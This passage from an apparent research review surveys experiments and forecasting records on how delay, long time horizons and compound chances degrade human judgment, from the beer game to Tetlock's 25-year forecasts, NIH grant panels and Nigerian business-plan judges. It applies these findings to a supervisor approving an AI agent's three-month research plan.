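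One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero, which meant ordering 65% of any shortage each week and ignoring orders that had not yet arrived. Faced with a shortage of 10 cases, such a player orders 6.5 extra cases a week for three weeks, or nearly 20 in all, before any of them arrive. This player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later climbed to 69. Another factory player, who counted everything on order, faced even sharper swings in demand but placed orders that varied less than the ones coming in. An overseer who checks a long project every week could make the first player's mistake by demanding a second correction while the first is still taking effect.

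The players also misjudged the cause of the swings afterwards, when they already knew the costs. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe the real figures. They blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused. Many concluded that they needed better demand forecasts, which would not have helped anyone who ignored the beer already on order.

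Better information about customer demand does not remove the swings in orders. They persisted when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player the range of possible demand and how likely each level was. Dogan and Sterman analysed games in which customers ordered four cases every week and all players knew this from the start. Orders still swung, by more at each step along the chain. Nothing outside the team had changed, so the players were reacting to one another and to their own earlier orders.

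The problem also occurs when people play alone. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes a game in which one person manages the industry that makes an economy's machinery and buildings. Each turn represents two years, and the only decision is how much capital to order. Players had complete information and unlimited time for each decision, yet they also underestimated the delay, neglected what they had already ordered and produced large cycles.

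In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) began to vary the difficulty systematically, using a 30-step task in which players tried to keep a stock near its target. In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) separately varied how late an action took effect and how strongly it changed demand as a side effect. Players fell further short of the best possible performance as either increased. In the hardest versions, many would have done better by making no corrections at all. This experiment comes closest to measuring how error grows with delay, although it tested people controlling a process rather than judging a plan.

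### Delays that people can see

The effect of a delay also depends on whether people notice it. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied this with a simulated forest fire, in which a player acts as fire chief and sends crews across a map. Crews take time to reach a fire, and the fire spreads while they travel. Players coped quite well with this visible delay, quickly learning to respond fast and with many crews. *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* (Brehmer, 1989) reports that they had considerable trouble when the program delayed the crews' reports or inserted a wait before orders took effect, possibly because a player can watch a crew travelling but has to infer that a report is out of date.

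People coped with visible delays, but only crudely. In *Achieving what cannot be done* (Brehmer and Nählinder, 2004), ten students fought 28 fires each in about an hour and a half. Nearby fires needed one crew, while distant ones needed four because they would have spread by the time help arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 crews to each nearby fire and 4.2 to each distant one. They also lost an average of 5.7 squares of forest to each distant fire, although they could have limited the loss to four by leaving the crews at the base and then sending them to the right places.

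Most students had moved their crews around the map before any fire broke out. Brehmer and Nählinder suspected this was a way to avoid predicting how fires would spread. In a second experiment, with 40 students, those who could not move crews in advance did not distinguish between fires that needed one crew and fires that needed four. People who handle a delay well may therefore have found a way to need less foresight. Similarly, a supervisor who reserves computing time for week nine could have an excellent record without being able to tell good long plans from bad ones.

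### Plans that pay off early

In the tasks above, people control a process from moment to moment, but an overseer more often chooses between strategies. Rahmandad and Gary studied how delay affects that choice in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (2020), where people ran a simulated service company. Longer delays moved both experienced managers and members of the public towards strategies with rapid returns, even when a slower strategy was better.

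*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, apparently an early report of the same project, describes one version in detail. Players set pay and the organisation of work over 24 simulated quarters, and repeated this four times. A strategy of good pay and skilled work lowered profits at first but was 50% more profitable in the long run than one of cheap labour. The 249 people who completed the task attentively then chose a final strategy. Long delays moved those choices towards cheap labour and reduced the resulting profits by about twice as much as random noise in the results did when delays were short. The delays, the noise and the players' backgrounds together explained only 7% of the variation in performance.

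The bias remained even though each player had by then seen 24 simulated years of results. Managers had no general advantage over the public. They trusted their prior beliefs more, so they did worse when the simulated company did not work as they expected. An overseer comparing two three-month plans may therefore favour the one with visible progress expected in week two. If so, her errors are in the same direction, and in the models in the previous section, errors of this kind grow fastest as plans get longer and are not removed by averaging.

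### Whether practice removes the loss

*Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, by Fu and Gonzalez, provides the strongest evidence that people can learn to handle delay. Twenty people each played a computer version of the beer game 20 times, always as the distributor. Each game covered 52 simulated weeks, and the timing of changes in demand varied between games. The average cost fell by about three-quarters, from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last.

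Half the players thought aloud during those three rounds. On average, each mentioned the beer on its way to them about twice in the first round and between six and seven times in the last. Remarks about the future rose from an average of 0.5 per player to seven. The players had evidently learned something about the delay itself, and had not just memorised a sequence of orders.

Fu and Gonzalez's game was easier than Sterman's because a computer played the other three positions and passed demand on without exaggerating it. In a second experiment, they also removed irrelevant figures from the screen. New players' first-round cost was 218, about 40% lower than in the first experiment, but after 20 rounds the two groups had almost the same costs. The simpler screen immediately gave new players some of the improvement that the earlier group had gained through practice.

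Other experiments found less improvement. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1993), players repeatedly launched a simulated product and set its price and production capacity. They improved on average, but practice did not reduce the harm done by complex feedback, and they did not gain insight into how the system worked. Brehmer and Nählinder's students improved after their first seven fires and then stopped improving. Together, the studies suggest that practice works when people face the same simple system many times, and helps less when actions have several indirect effects.

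Fu and Gonzalez's players gained 20 simulated years of experience in a laboratory. A manager of year-long plans would need 20 real years to complete as many rounds, and the supervisor would need five years to see 20 three-month programmes, one after another. Her field, AI research, changes so fast that what she learned in the first year might not apply in the fifth.

### Judging a chain of events

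Delay is only part of the difficulty, because people also misjudge chances that depend on several things going right. Maya Bar-Hillel showed this with simple bets in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973). People chose between pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, replacing it each time | 48% |
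| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, the reverse of the true order. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them and adjust it too little, so the 90% makes the long chain look good and the 10% makes the repeated risk look small.

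These judgments took seconds and involved no unknown facts, so lack of experience with long plans cannot explain them. The true chances differ by only a few percentage points, and the bets alone do not show how badly people would misjudge a longer chain. Still, it is worrying that people overestimate the chance that every step will succeed. If each of the programme's thirteen weeks had a 90% chance of going well, and all had to, the programme would have a 25% chance of success. A supervisor who starts from 90% and adjusts too little will overestimate that chance and approve the plan.

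Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Kahneman described a test with 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. The forecasts reached up to 18 months ahead. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen, but the average estimates were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second.

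This finding matters for AI oversight because an agent can add detail to a plan with almost no effort. But more detail doesn't always make success less likely. "Collect the data, and then train five models" adds a requirement, whereas "if the data are poor, use the public set" adds another way to succeed. Readers have to tell the two apart, though both make a plan feel more thorough. The wording of the question also matters. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, far fewer people rated a combination of two facts as more common than one of them when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description than when asked what percentage did.

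### Predicting how long work will take

People also imagine a plan step by step when they predict when their own work will be done, and their predictions are usually too early. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy. In one of the classic experiments, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their undergraduate theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 56. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they still predicted only 49 days on average.

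Few students write more than one thesis, so this plan lay beyond their experience. But they were also too optimistic about everyday tasks lasting days, which they had done many times. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting, about three-quarters of the remarks were about how the work would go, and only 7% were about their own past. Recalling past projects did not help by itself, but predictions became realistic when people also had to explain how their experience applied to the present task. Reference-class forecasting develops this idea further. Having experience with tasks of the same length is therefore not enough, because people may not use that experience when they predict.

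In the final study, observers predicted when somebody else would finish a task. They were less optimistic than the people doing the work and tended to predict dates that were too late. This is encouraging for oversight, because an overseer is an observer of the agent's plan. Someone outside a project is less absorbed in imagining how it will go and gives more weight to the delays that projects usually have.

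However, the observers were more pessimistic without being better at telling which plans would overrun. An overseer who adds a month to every plan reduces her average error but still can't tell which ones will run late. The observers were also predicting completion dates for a familiar kind of task, where anyone can guess the usual delays. They were not judging whether an unfamiliar strategy would work. Supervisors are also seldom pure observers, because a supervisor who asked for the programme and needs its results shares some of the planner's reasons for optimism.

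### How far ahead experts look

Experience might also help people think further ahead, though research on chess long suggested that it doesn't. As Larrick and Feiler recount, Adriaan de Groot found that masters did not search more deeply for the best move than other players did. They immediately saw a few good moves, an ability that later studies traced to their memory of meaningful positions. On that account, the supervisor's skill would extend roughly as far as the projects she remembers.

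In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found, by contrast, that stronger players look further ahead. They used a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares, simple enough for a computer model to reproduce how people choose. The model scores positions by their visible features and then explores the most promising sequences of moves. The researchers fitted it to each player's choices to estimate how many moves ahead that player looked. The result held both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on phones. The model also predicted players' eye movements and the time they took, which makes it more believable as a description of their thinking.

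Practice can thus help people plan more steps ahead, as well as recognize more patterns. But these games last minutes, a player can complete hundreds of them, and every move has a known effect on the board. The supervisor has no such rules for predicting how the data collected in week three will affect the models in week seven, and looking more steps ahead helps only if each predicted step is roughly right.

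### From minutes to months

All the experiments with simulated delays ran for minutes or hours, so applying their results to a three-month plan needs justification. They do reproduce the need to act several times before seeing what the first action did. In the beer game, players place three or four more orders before the first one arrives. In the supervisor's programme, six weekly reviews might pass between a bad choice in week two and its consequences in week nine. If the number of decisions in between causes the trouble, it should occur whether the delay lasts minutes or months. Months also add difficulties that a 90-minute session leaves out. People forget why they chose something or move to other jobs, and unrelated events obscure what caused a result.

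Sterman considered the objection that real organisations have records, colleagues and time to think. He answered that managers' information is often late and contradictory, that they have many other decisions to make, and that their consultants share the same limits. His one-person game gives this answer some support, since players still did badly with unlimited time and complete information. He also showed that American production between 1947 and 1987 swung in the same pattern as the game, with larger swings in raw materials than in retail sales. That evidence is weaker, because ordering in batches, changing prices and rationing by suppliers can produce similar swings.

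The reply is clearly right that a firm with an order book avoids the players' most common mistake, which is forgetting the goods they have on order. Sterman did not find it credible that real managers make this mistake, and suspected that the trouble in actual markets comes from firms not knowing one another's orders. A supervisor can likewise keep a list of every correction that has yet to take effect. The list would keep her from demanding the same correction twice, but it would not show whether the choice in week two was sound.

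Records of finished projects could help with that. Ten research groups that each completed four three-month programmes a year would produce 40 results in one year, as many as one person running them in sequence would see in ten. For the supervisor to learn from them, somebody would have to write down a prediction for each programme before it began, and the programmes would have to resemble the one she is judging. Reading about 40 projects might also teach her less than running them. The experiments on delay all had people learn from their own decisions, so they don't show how much of the supervisor's missing experience other people's records can replace.

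## Forecasting records and distance in time

Approving a plan includes predicting its results. When the supervisor signs off the three-month programme, she is predicting that it will work, even if she doesn't state a probability. Forecasters do state probabilities, which people later check against what happened. Unlike the laboratory games, their records therefore contain many thousands of judgments about real events weeks, months or years away.

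The usual measure of a forecaster's error is the *Brier score*. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

### From weeks to a year

Philip Tetlock's team ran the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, for an American intelligence research agency. Most of its forecasts looked one to six months ahead, a range that includes the supervisor's thirteen weeks. Most adults have watched world events over such periods many times, though few have tracked how accurate their own predictions were.

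An unpublished report from the project plotted accuracy against the number of days left before a question closed. Luke Muehlhauser reproduced the chart in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Accuracy in the chart is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the same pairwise measure of discrimination used for the four judges in the first section.

About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. Superforecasters, whom the project had picked for their records, did substantially better than chance that far ahead, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Just before a question closed, both groups were almost always right.

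If superforecasters were as accurate 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead, nearly all the accuracy they lost by forecasting further ahead was lost within the first four months, a period longer than a thirteen-week plan. Muehlhauser considers the chart compatible with a fairly slow decline beyond a year, but it is not enough to confirm one. The chart's longest-range results also come from the minority of questions that stayed open for a year, which may differ in kind from questions that closed within a month.

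### When longer questions look easier

Such differences in kind can make distant forecasts look more accurate than near ones. Suppose forecasters answer a hard question that closes in ten days and an easy one that closes in 300. On the hard question, their error is 0.24 ten days out and 0.20 on the last day. On the easy one, it is 0.04 at 300 days and 0.02 at 100. The error grows with distance on both questions, but when the four figures are pooled, the two most distant forecasts have the smallest errors. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

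In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous researcher niplav studied how forecasting accuracy changes with distance in time, using records from two websites where hobbyists make predictions. PredictionBook supplied about 44,000 forecasts on 13,356 questions, and Metaculus supplied 228,872 on 916 questions. On both sites, about half the forecasts were made for no more than four months ahead. The table gives the correlation between distance and Brier score, so a positive number means that error rises with distance.

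| Comparison | PredictionBook | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| One question against another | −0.05 | +0.02 (no clear trend) |
| Forecasts on the same question | Error rises with distance | Error rises with distance (average +0.19) |

On PredictionBook, questions that stayed open longer received slightly better forecasts, but on any given question early forecasts tended to be worse than late ones. This is probably because people choose what to ask, and long-range questions often concern things that change slowly, such as population, while short-range ones more often concern elections and markets. The correlations across questions between time open and accuracy are tiny, so they are poor evidence that long-range questions are easier. But they show that simply comparing long-range and short-range questions can completely hide the effect of distance in time.

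A laboratory could make the same mistake with its own approvals. If it allowed three-month plans only for well-understood work and tried its most speculative ideas in two-week projects, its reviewers would appear to judge long plans better than short ones. Their record would be weak evidence of how well they could judge a novel three-month plan.

Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this problem but creates another. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a fixed date, and these become easier to forecast as the date approaches, even if forecasters learn nothing new about the causes. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each week, the chance that it happens within a year is 41%, and a forecaster who knows this has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If it still hasn't happened with thirteen weeks left, the chance is 12% and the expected score is 0.11. The expected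 error falls by about half because the event has less time to happen.

Forecasters also receive news while a question is open, so comparing early and late forecasts on the same question is like comparing the supervisor's judgment on the first day with her judgment in week ten. It shows what she gains by waiting. To learn how much harder a thirteen-week plan is to judge than a two-week one, she would need similar plans of different lengths.

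The same data also give no reliable estimate of how far ahead forecasts become nearly random. When niplav fitted two plausible curves to the Metaculus forecasts, one put that point at 638 days and the other at 111, although both fitted the data almost equally well.

### Five, ten and 25 years ahead

Tetlock and colleagues studied much longer periods, using forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that they could finally score in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance of each event within five, ten and 25 years. Nobody could have repeatedly made 25-year forecasts and seen the results.

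In both years, participants judged which of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2006, did so. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would secede.

The researchers identified specialists by what participants said about themselves. In 1988, four of the thirteen said a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, participants rated their own expertise from one to five and were told to choose four or five only if they had written on the subject. Eleven qualified as specialists on nuclear proliferation and nine on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

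The table shows average Brier scores. The base-rate forecast gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this forecast is a demanding standard.

| Subject and distance | Cases in which the event happened | Base-rate forecast | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
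| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists clearly beat generalists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders. Their advantage on nuclear weapons was mainly in distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't, as both groups were well calibrated. On average, specialists gave a 72% chance of going nuclear to countries that did so within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%.

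Error grew with distance in time for both subjects, about 2.5 times as fast for border forecasts as for nuclear ones. Part of this growth occurred because more happens in 25 years than in five, and Brier scores tend to be worse when outcomes are less certain. Comparing the forecasters with a base-rate forecast allows for this. Border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base-rate forecast's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. Nuclear specialists' error was about two-thirds lower at ten years and half lower at 25. These fractions are rough because they come from rounded scores, but they suggest that foresight faded slowly for nuclear forecasts and faster for border forecasts.

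Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the fields differ in how much reliable knowledge they offer. The steps to building a bomb follow from physics and engineering, whereas political science has fewer firm principles about when borders change. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea's first nuclear test came nine years later. The supervisor's error on a long plan may therefore depend as much on how well anyone understands the subject as on how many weeks the plan runs.

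The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Tetlock and colleagues list themselves. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and the whole nuclear result depends on three countries. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. They spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had also picked slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and the period was fairly calm.

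A further weakness is that the forecasts can be checked against only one course of history. Nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and generalists put it at 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, where higher is worse. Someone who approves plans with a small chance of disaster can likewise have the best record in the organisation until a disaster happens.

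Tetlock's earlier work on the same project is the source of an older claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance at about five years. Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found that accuracy dropped less between short and long forecasts than he had assumed. The 25-year results also count against a general five-year limit, although they come from questions selected to be answerable.

### What old predictions can teach

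Muehlhauser, working for Open Philanthropy, tried to score long-range predictions made decades ago and commissioned a new study, but concluded that such exercises teach little. Many of the predictions are too vague to score. A 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not define "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 prediction concerned the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

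Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend, so a good record may only mean that the questions were easy. In most exercises, nobody had firm plans to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. When one forecasting method did better than another, researchers could seldom show why.

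Muehlhauser's last reason is that old forecasting exercises may not resemble the forecasts an organisation has to make today. Tetlock's questions had clear wording, fixed answers and usable base rates, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff predicted the results of grants quickly, often in imprecise terms and without comparable past cases. The supervisor is in much the same position as those staff. If she writes only that the programme "looks promising" in her approval note, nobody will be able to score her forecast in three months.

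### Executives who learn the result every year

Quick and repeated feedback does not guarantee good calibration. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market by senior finance executives. Every quarter from 2001 to 2011, the executives predicted the market's return over the next year and gave a range that should have contained the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 36% of the time overall and 59% of the time in the calmest quarters.

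The executives were all predicting the same market, and the survey covered only about ten separate years, so their thousands of forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. A few extreme years could account for much of the failure. The width of their ranges is better evidence. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points, whereas the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide.

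The executives were also overconfident about the average yearly return over ten years, but less so. This could be because good and bad years partly cancel in an average, rather than because the executives understood the distant future better. If yearly returns were independent, a ten-year average would vary about 3.2 times less than a single year's return, and a range of about 13 points would be wide enough. An executive who gave a range of 14.5 points for both would look badly overconfident about next year and about right for the decade. Good and bad outcomes may not cancel this way in a plan whose steps depend on earlier steps.

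Executives who gave overly narrow forecast ranges for the market did the same for their own companies' projects, where they had far more knowledge and influence. Their firms also tended to invest and borrow more, though Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that overconfidence was the cause.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study, tracked individual executives over twelve years. It found that the executives made central predictions that were right on average, and that they widened their ranges considerably after a miss, but not enough. According to Benefits Canada, a trade magazine, an executive who had missed widened the range by about 7.5 points and needed to widen it by another 23.1. Even the executives with the longest records never became well calibrated.

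Executives who made one-year forecasts year after year had experience with that time span. They received a clear number as feedback each time but still learned slowly, because they had started out so sure of themselves. An overseer who has carried out plans as long as the one being judged may therefore still be too confident about it.

### AI forecasters

Overseers may soon ask AI models to forecast how a plan will turn out. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events, at different times before the result. Both generally became more accurate as the result approached. Some models beat the market when the result was still far off, but the market was most accurate near the end because traders reacted faster to breaking news. That late advantage is of little use to an overseer who must decide on a plan at the start.

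Most such tests cover fairly short periods. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average question was settled 38 days after the forecast, less than half the length of the supervisor's programme. Comparisons with people can also be circular, because a model that can find a market's odds in its training data or search results can match the crowd by copying them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this problem and proposes measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast instead. A model that relies on copying could not do so for the supervisor's programme, because no crowd is trading on it.

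Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the scores are out of date. Long-range tests will keep having this problem, because checking a model's forecasts for the year ahead takes a year, and by then developers will usually have replaced the model. Researchers can instead ask a new model about past events, but they have to make sure it has not already seen the answers.

### Predicting an event and predicting a plan's effect

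Nearly all the records above concern events that the forecaster could do nothing about. An overseer's decision changes what happens, so she needs to forecast what difference the plan will make. The Manifund research proposal *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* distinguishes "state" forecasts, which predict what will happen, from "impact" forecasts, which predict what difference an action will make, and notes that most research has studied state forecasts.

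Suppose the supervisor thinks her laboratory has a 60% chance of beating the current method within three months if the programme goes ahead, and a 50% chance if the staff carry on with their existing work. The case for approval rests on the ten-point difference. If each estimate is typically off by ten points and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by 14 points, which is more than the difference itself. But if she is too optimistic about the whole field, the same error affects both estimates and cancels out when she compares them. An overseer could therefore be poor at forecasting results and good at comparing plans, or the reverse, and a record of state forecasts would not show which.

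Impact forecasts are also harder to check, because we can observe what happens with the action or without it, but not both. The proposal on Manifund is to measure how the accuracy of such forecasts declines with distance in time. It would use randomised trials, in which a comparison group shows what would have happened without the action.

There is some evidence that people can predict research findings. *Forecasting Social Science* analysed 53,298 forecasts from 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted the actual effect well. An overseer who forecasts the same way would rank plans fairly well but tend to expect too much from them.

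## How well panels, investors and managers pick long projects

Research funders, investors and governments regularly approve plans that other people wrote and will spend years carrying out. These decisions are the closest human precedent for the supervisor's decision on the three-month programme. Like her, they read a detailed proposal, and their verdict usually decides whether the work happens. Their accuracy is hard to measure because nobody learns how a rejected project would have turned out.

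### Grant panels and the papers that followed

The largest record comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of biomedical research. Its main grant, the R01, usually pays for three to five years of work. For most of the period from 1980 to 2008, up to three scientists read each 25-page application and gave it a first score. The panel set aside the weakest 40–50% and discussed the rest, which every member then scored anonymously. NIH converted the average score into a percentile, with 0 the best, and generally funded applications in that order until the money ran out. Many reviewers run laboratories on such grants, so the senior ones have probably carried out projects of this length themselves.

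NIH funded 137,215 of these grants in the period. Their success is usually measured by the papers published within five years of approval and the citations those papers had received by the end of 2013. Among grants from the same field and year, given to applicants with similar track records, those scored ten percentile points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, and 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%. The panels had therefore noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show. However, 44% of the grants were renewals, so for many projects the panel could already see the results of earlier work.

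Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When one grant was above the median for citations and another was below it, the first had the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

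The two results are compatible. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, a difference of one percentile point in score went with a difference of 9.6 citations. Scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so a difference of one standard deviation went with about 54 citations. But citations per grant had a standard deviation of about 600, because a few projects produce enormously influential papers. Dividing 54 by 600 gives a correlation of 0.09, which means that scores accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in citations. A funder choosing thousands of projects still benefits from an average gain of 54 citations on each, but somebody deciding on a single project learns very little from its score.

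### What the rejected projects would have shown

Both analyses cover only projects that NIH funded. This causes *range restriction*, in which a relationship looks weaker because the data include only a narrow range of cases. If reviewers can tell workable plans from hopeless ones and reject the hopeless ones, the analyses miss that skill because the rejected plans aren't in the data.

Suppose that scores and results are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 across all applications. If the funder accepts the top-scoring 20%, range restriction lowers the correlation among accepted projects to 0.26, and the share of variation explained drops from 25% to 7%. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.09 among the top 20% implies about 0.19 across all applications, or roughly 4% of the variation. Citations are far from normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide. They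 suggest that range restriction hides some of the panels' skill, but probably not a strong ability to predict which projects will do best.

Exceptions to the funding order can distort the record further. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, which would normally have ruled them out. NIH officials funded them anyway, presumably because they saw strengths that the panels had missed or undervalued. Within this small group, grants with worse scores received more citations. Anyone who studied only these grants would conclude that worse scores predict better results. The supervisor could misread her own record in the same way if she approves weak-looking plans only when she knows something else in their favour.

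### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers often check whether reviewers agree instead of measuring how accurate they are. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an experiment at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that recreated four NIH panels. In all, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

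| Scores compared | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers before discussion | 0.08 |
| Members of the same panel after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels after discussion | −0.05 |

Discussion made each panel's scores look almost reliable, but a different panel would have scored the same applications quite differently. Carnes and Pier found that members spent part of each meeting telling one another what a given score should mean. The more time a panel spent on this, the more its members' scores converged, though four panels are too few to establish a pattern. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer consistently converted the number of weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers used different conversions. So if the supervisor convened three colleagues and they agreed, she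 would learn little about whether three others would agree with them.

Range restriction also affects agreement. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee point out in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. They examined 72 proposals, each scored by three reviewers, for biomedical projects of up to three years. *Inter-rater reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers, was about 0.4 across all 72. When they kept only the best-scoring proposals, it was much lower and sometimes zero.

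If the variance between proposals is 1 and the variance between reviewers is 1.7, reliability is 1/2.7, or 0.37. If the variance between the best proposals is only 0.1, reliability among them falls to 0.06, even though the variance between reviewers is still 1.7. Erosheva and colleagues therefore argue that such data cannot show whether reviewers can rank the best proposals, since the reviewers were using a scale meant for all of them. Asking them to compare only the finalists would be a fairer test.

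But range restriction does not explain all the disagreement. In a larger experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had rejected, and agreement was still low. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 for average ratings in nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 in six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

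Choosing reviewers by background may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement varied with reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, among other factors. Most of the effects were small. Reviewers of the same gender agreed slightly more, but that gives little reason to think they were right more often.

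### Twenty judges and 2,500 Nigerian businesses

Business-plan competitions provide a better test when researchers also follow the losers. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone studied YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition that attracted almost 24,000 applications in its first year. After a first screening and a four-day course, 4,517 people submitted full business plans. The 1,200 winners received grants averaging almost $50,000. The organisers chose 480 winners for their high scores and drew the other 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists.

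Twenty judges marked the three-year business plans. They included business owners and people who worked with successful Nigerian firms, so many of them probably had experience with plans of that length. They did not meet the applicants or see their names. A plan averaged 13,000 words, plus spreadsheets, and a judge usually spent 30 to 45 minutes on it, barely enough to read it once. The researchers measured survival, employment, sales and profits after three years. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the grants helped firms grow.

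The judges' scores did not predict survival, sales or profits in either group. Winners with higher scores had slightly more employees, but this link weakened once McKenzie and Sansone accounted for the larger grants that high scorers received. They then tested how well different methods predicted which non-winners would be in business three years later. They trained each method on 80% of the firms and tested its predictions on the rest.

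| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Giving every firm the same prediction | 59% |
| Judges' scores | No better than that |
| Applicant's score on a short test of abstract reasoning | 67% |
| Two simple models designed by economists | 64% and 67% |
| Three machine-learning methods, with up to 566 pieces of information | 60% to 66% |

The simple models mainly used facts such as the applicant's age, sex, reasoning ability and type of business. Machine learning added little because it mostly selected the same facts. None of the methods was good at finding the most successful firms either. The firms that the judges scored highest included 13–16% of those that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits, compared with about 20% for most of the other methods and 10% for random choice. These estimates are imprecise because each test involved only about 21 top firms.

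The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because they had not seen results for most of the firms before scoring the rest. But range restriction is a less plausible explanation for poor predictions here than it is for the NIH panels, since scores ran from 2 to 91 out of 100 and the firms' results varied enormously. Firms with very low scores did no worse than the rest, which suggests that the judges were not good at spotting bad plans either.

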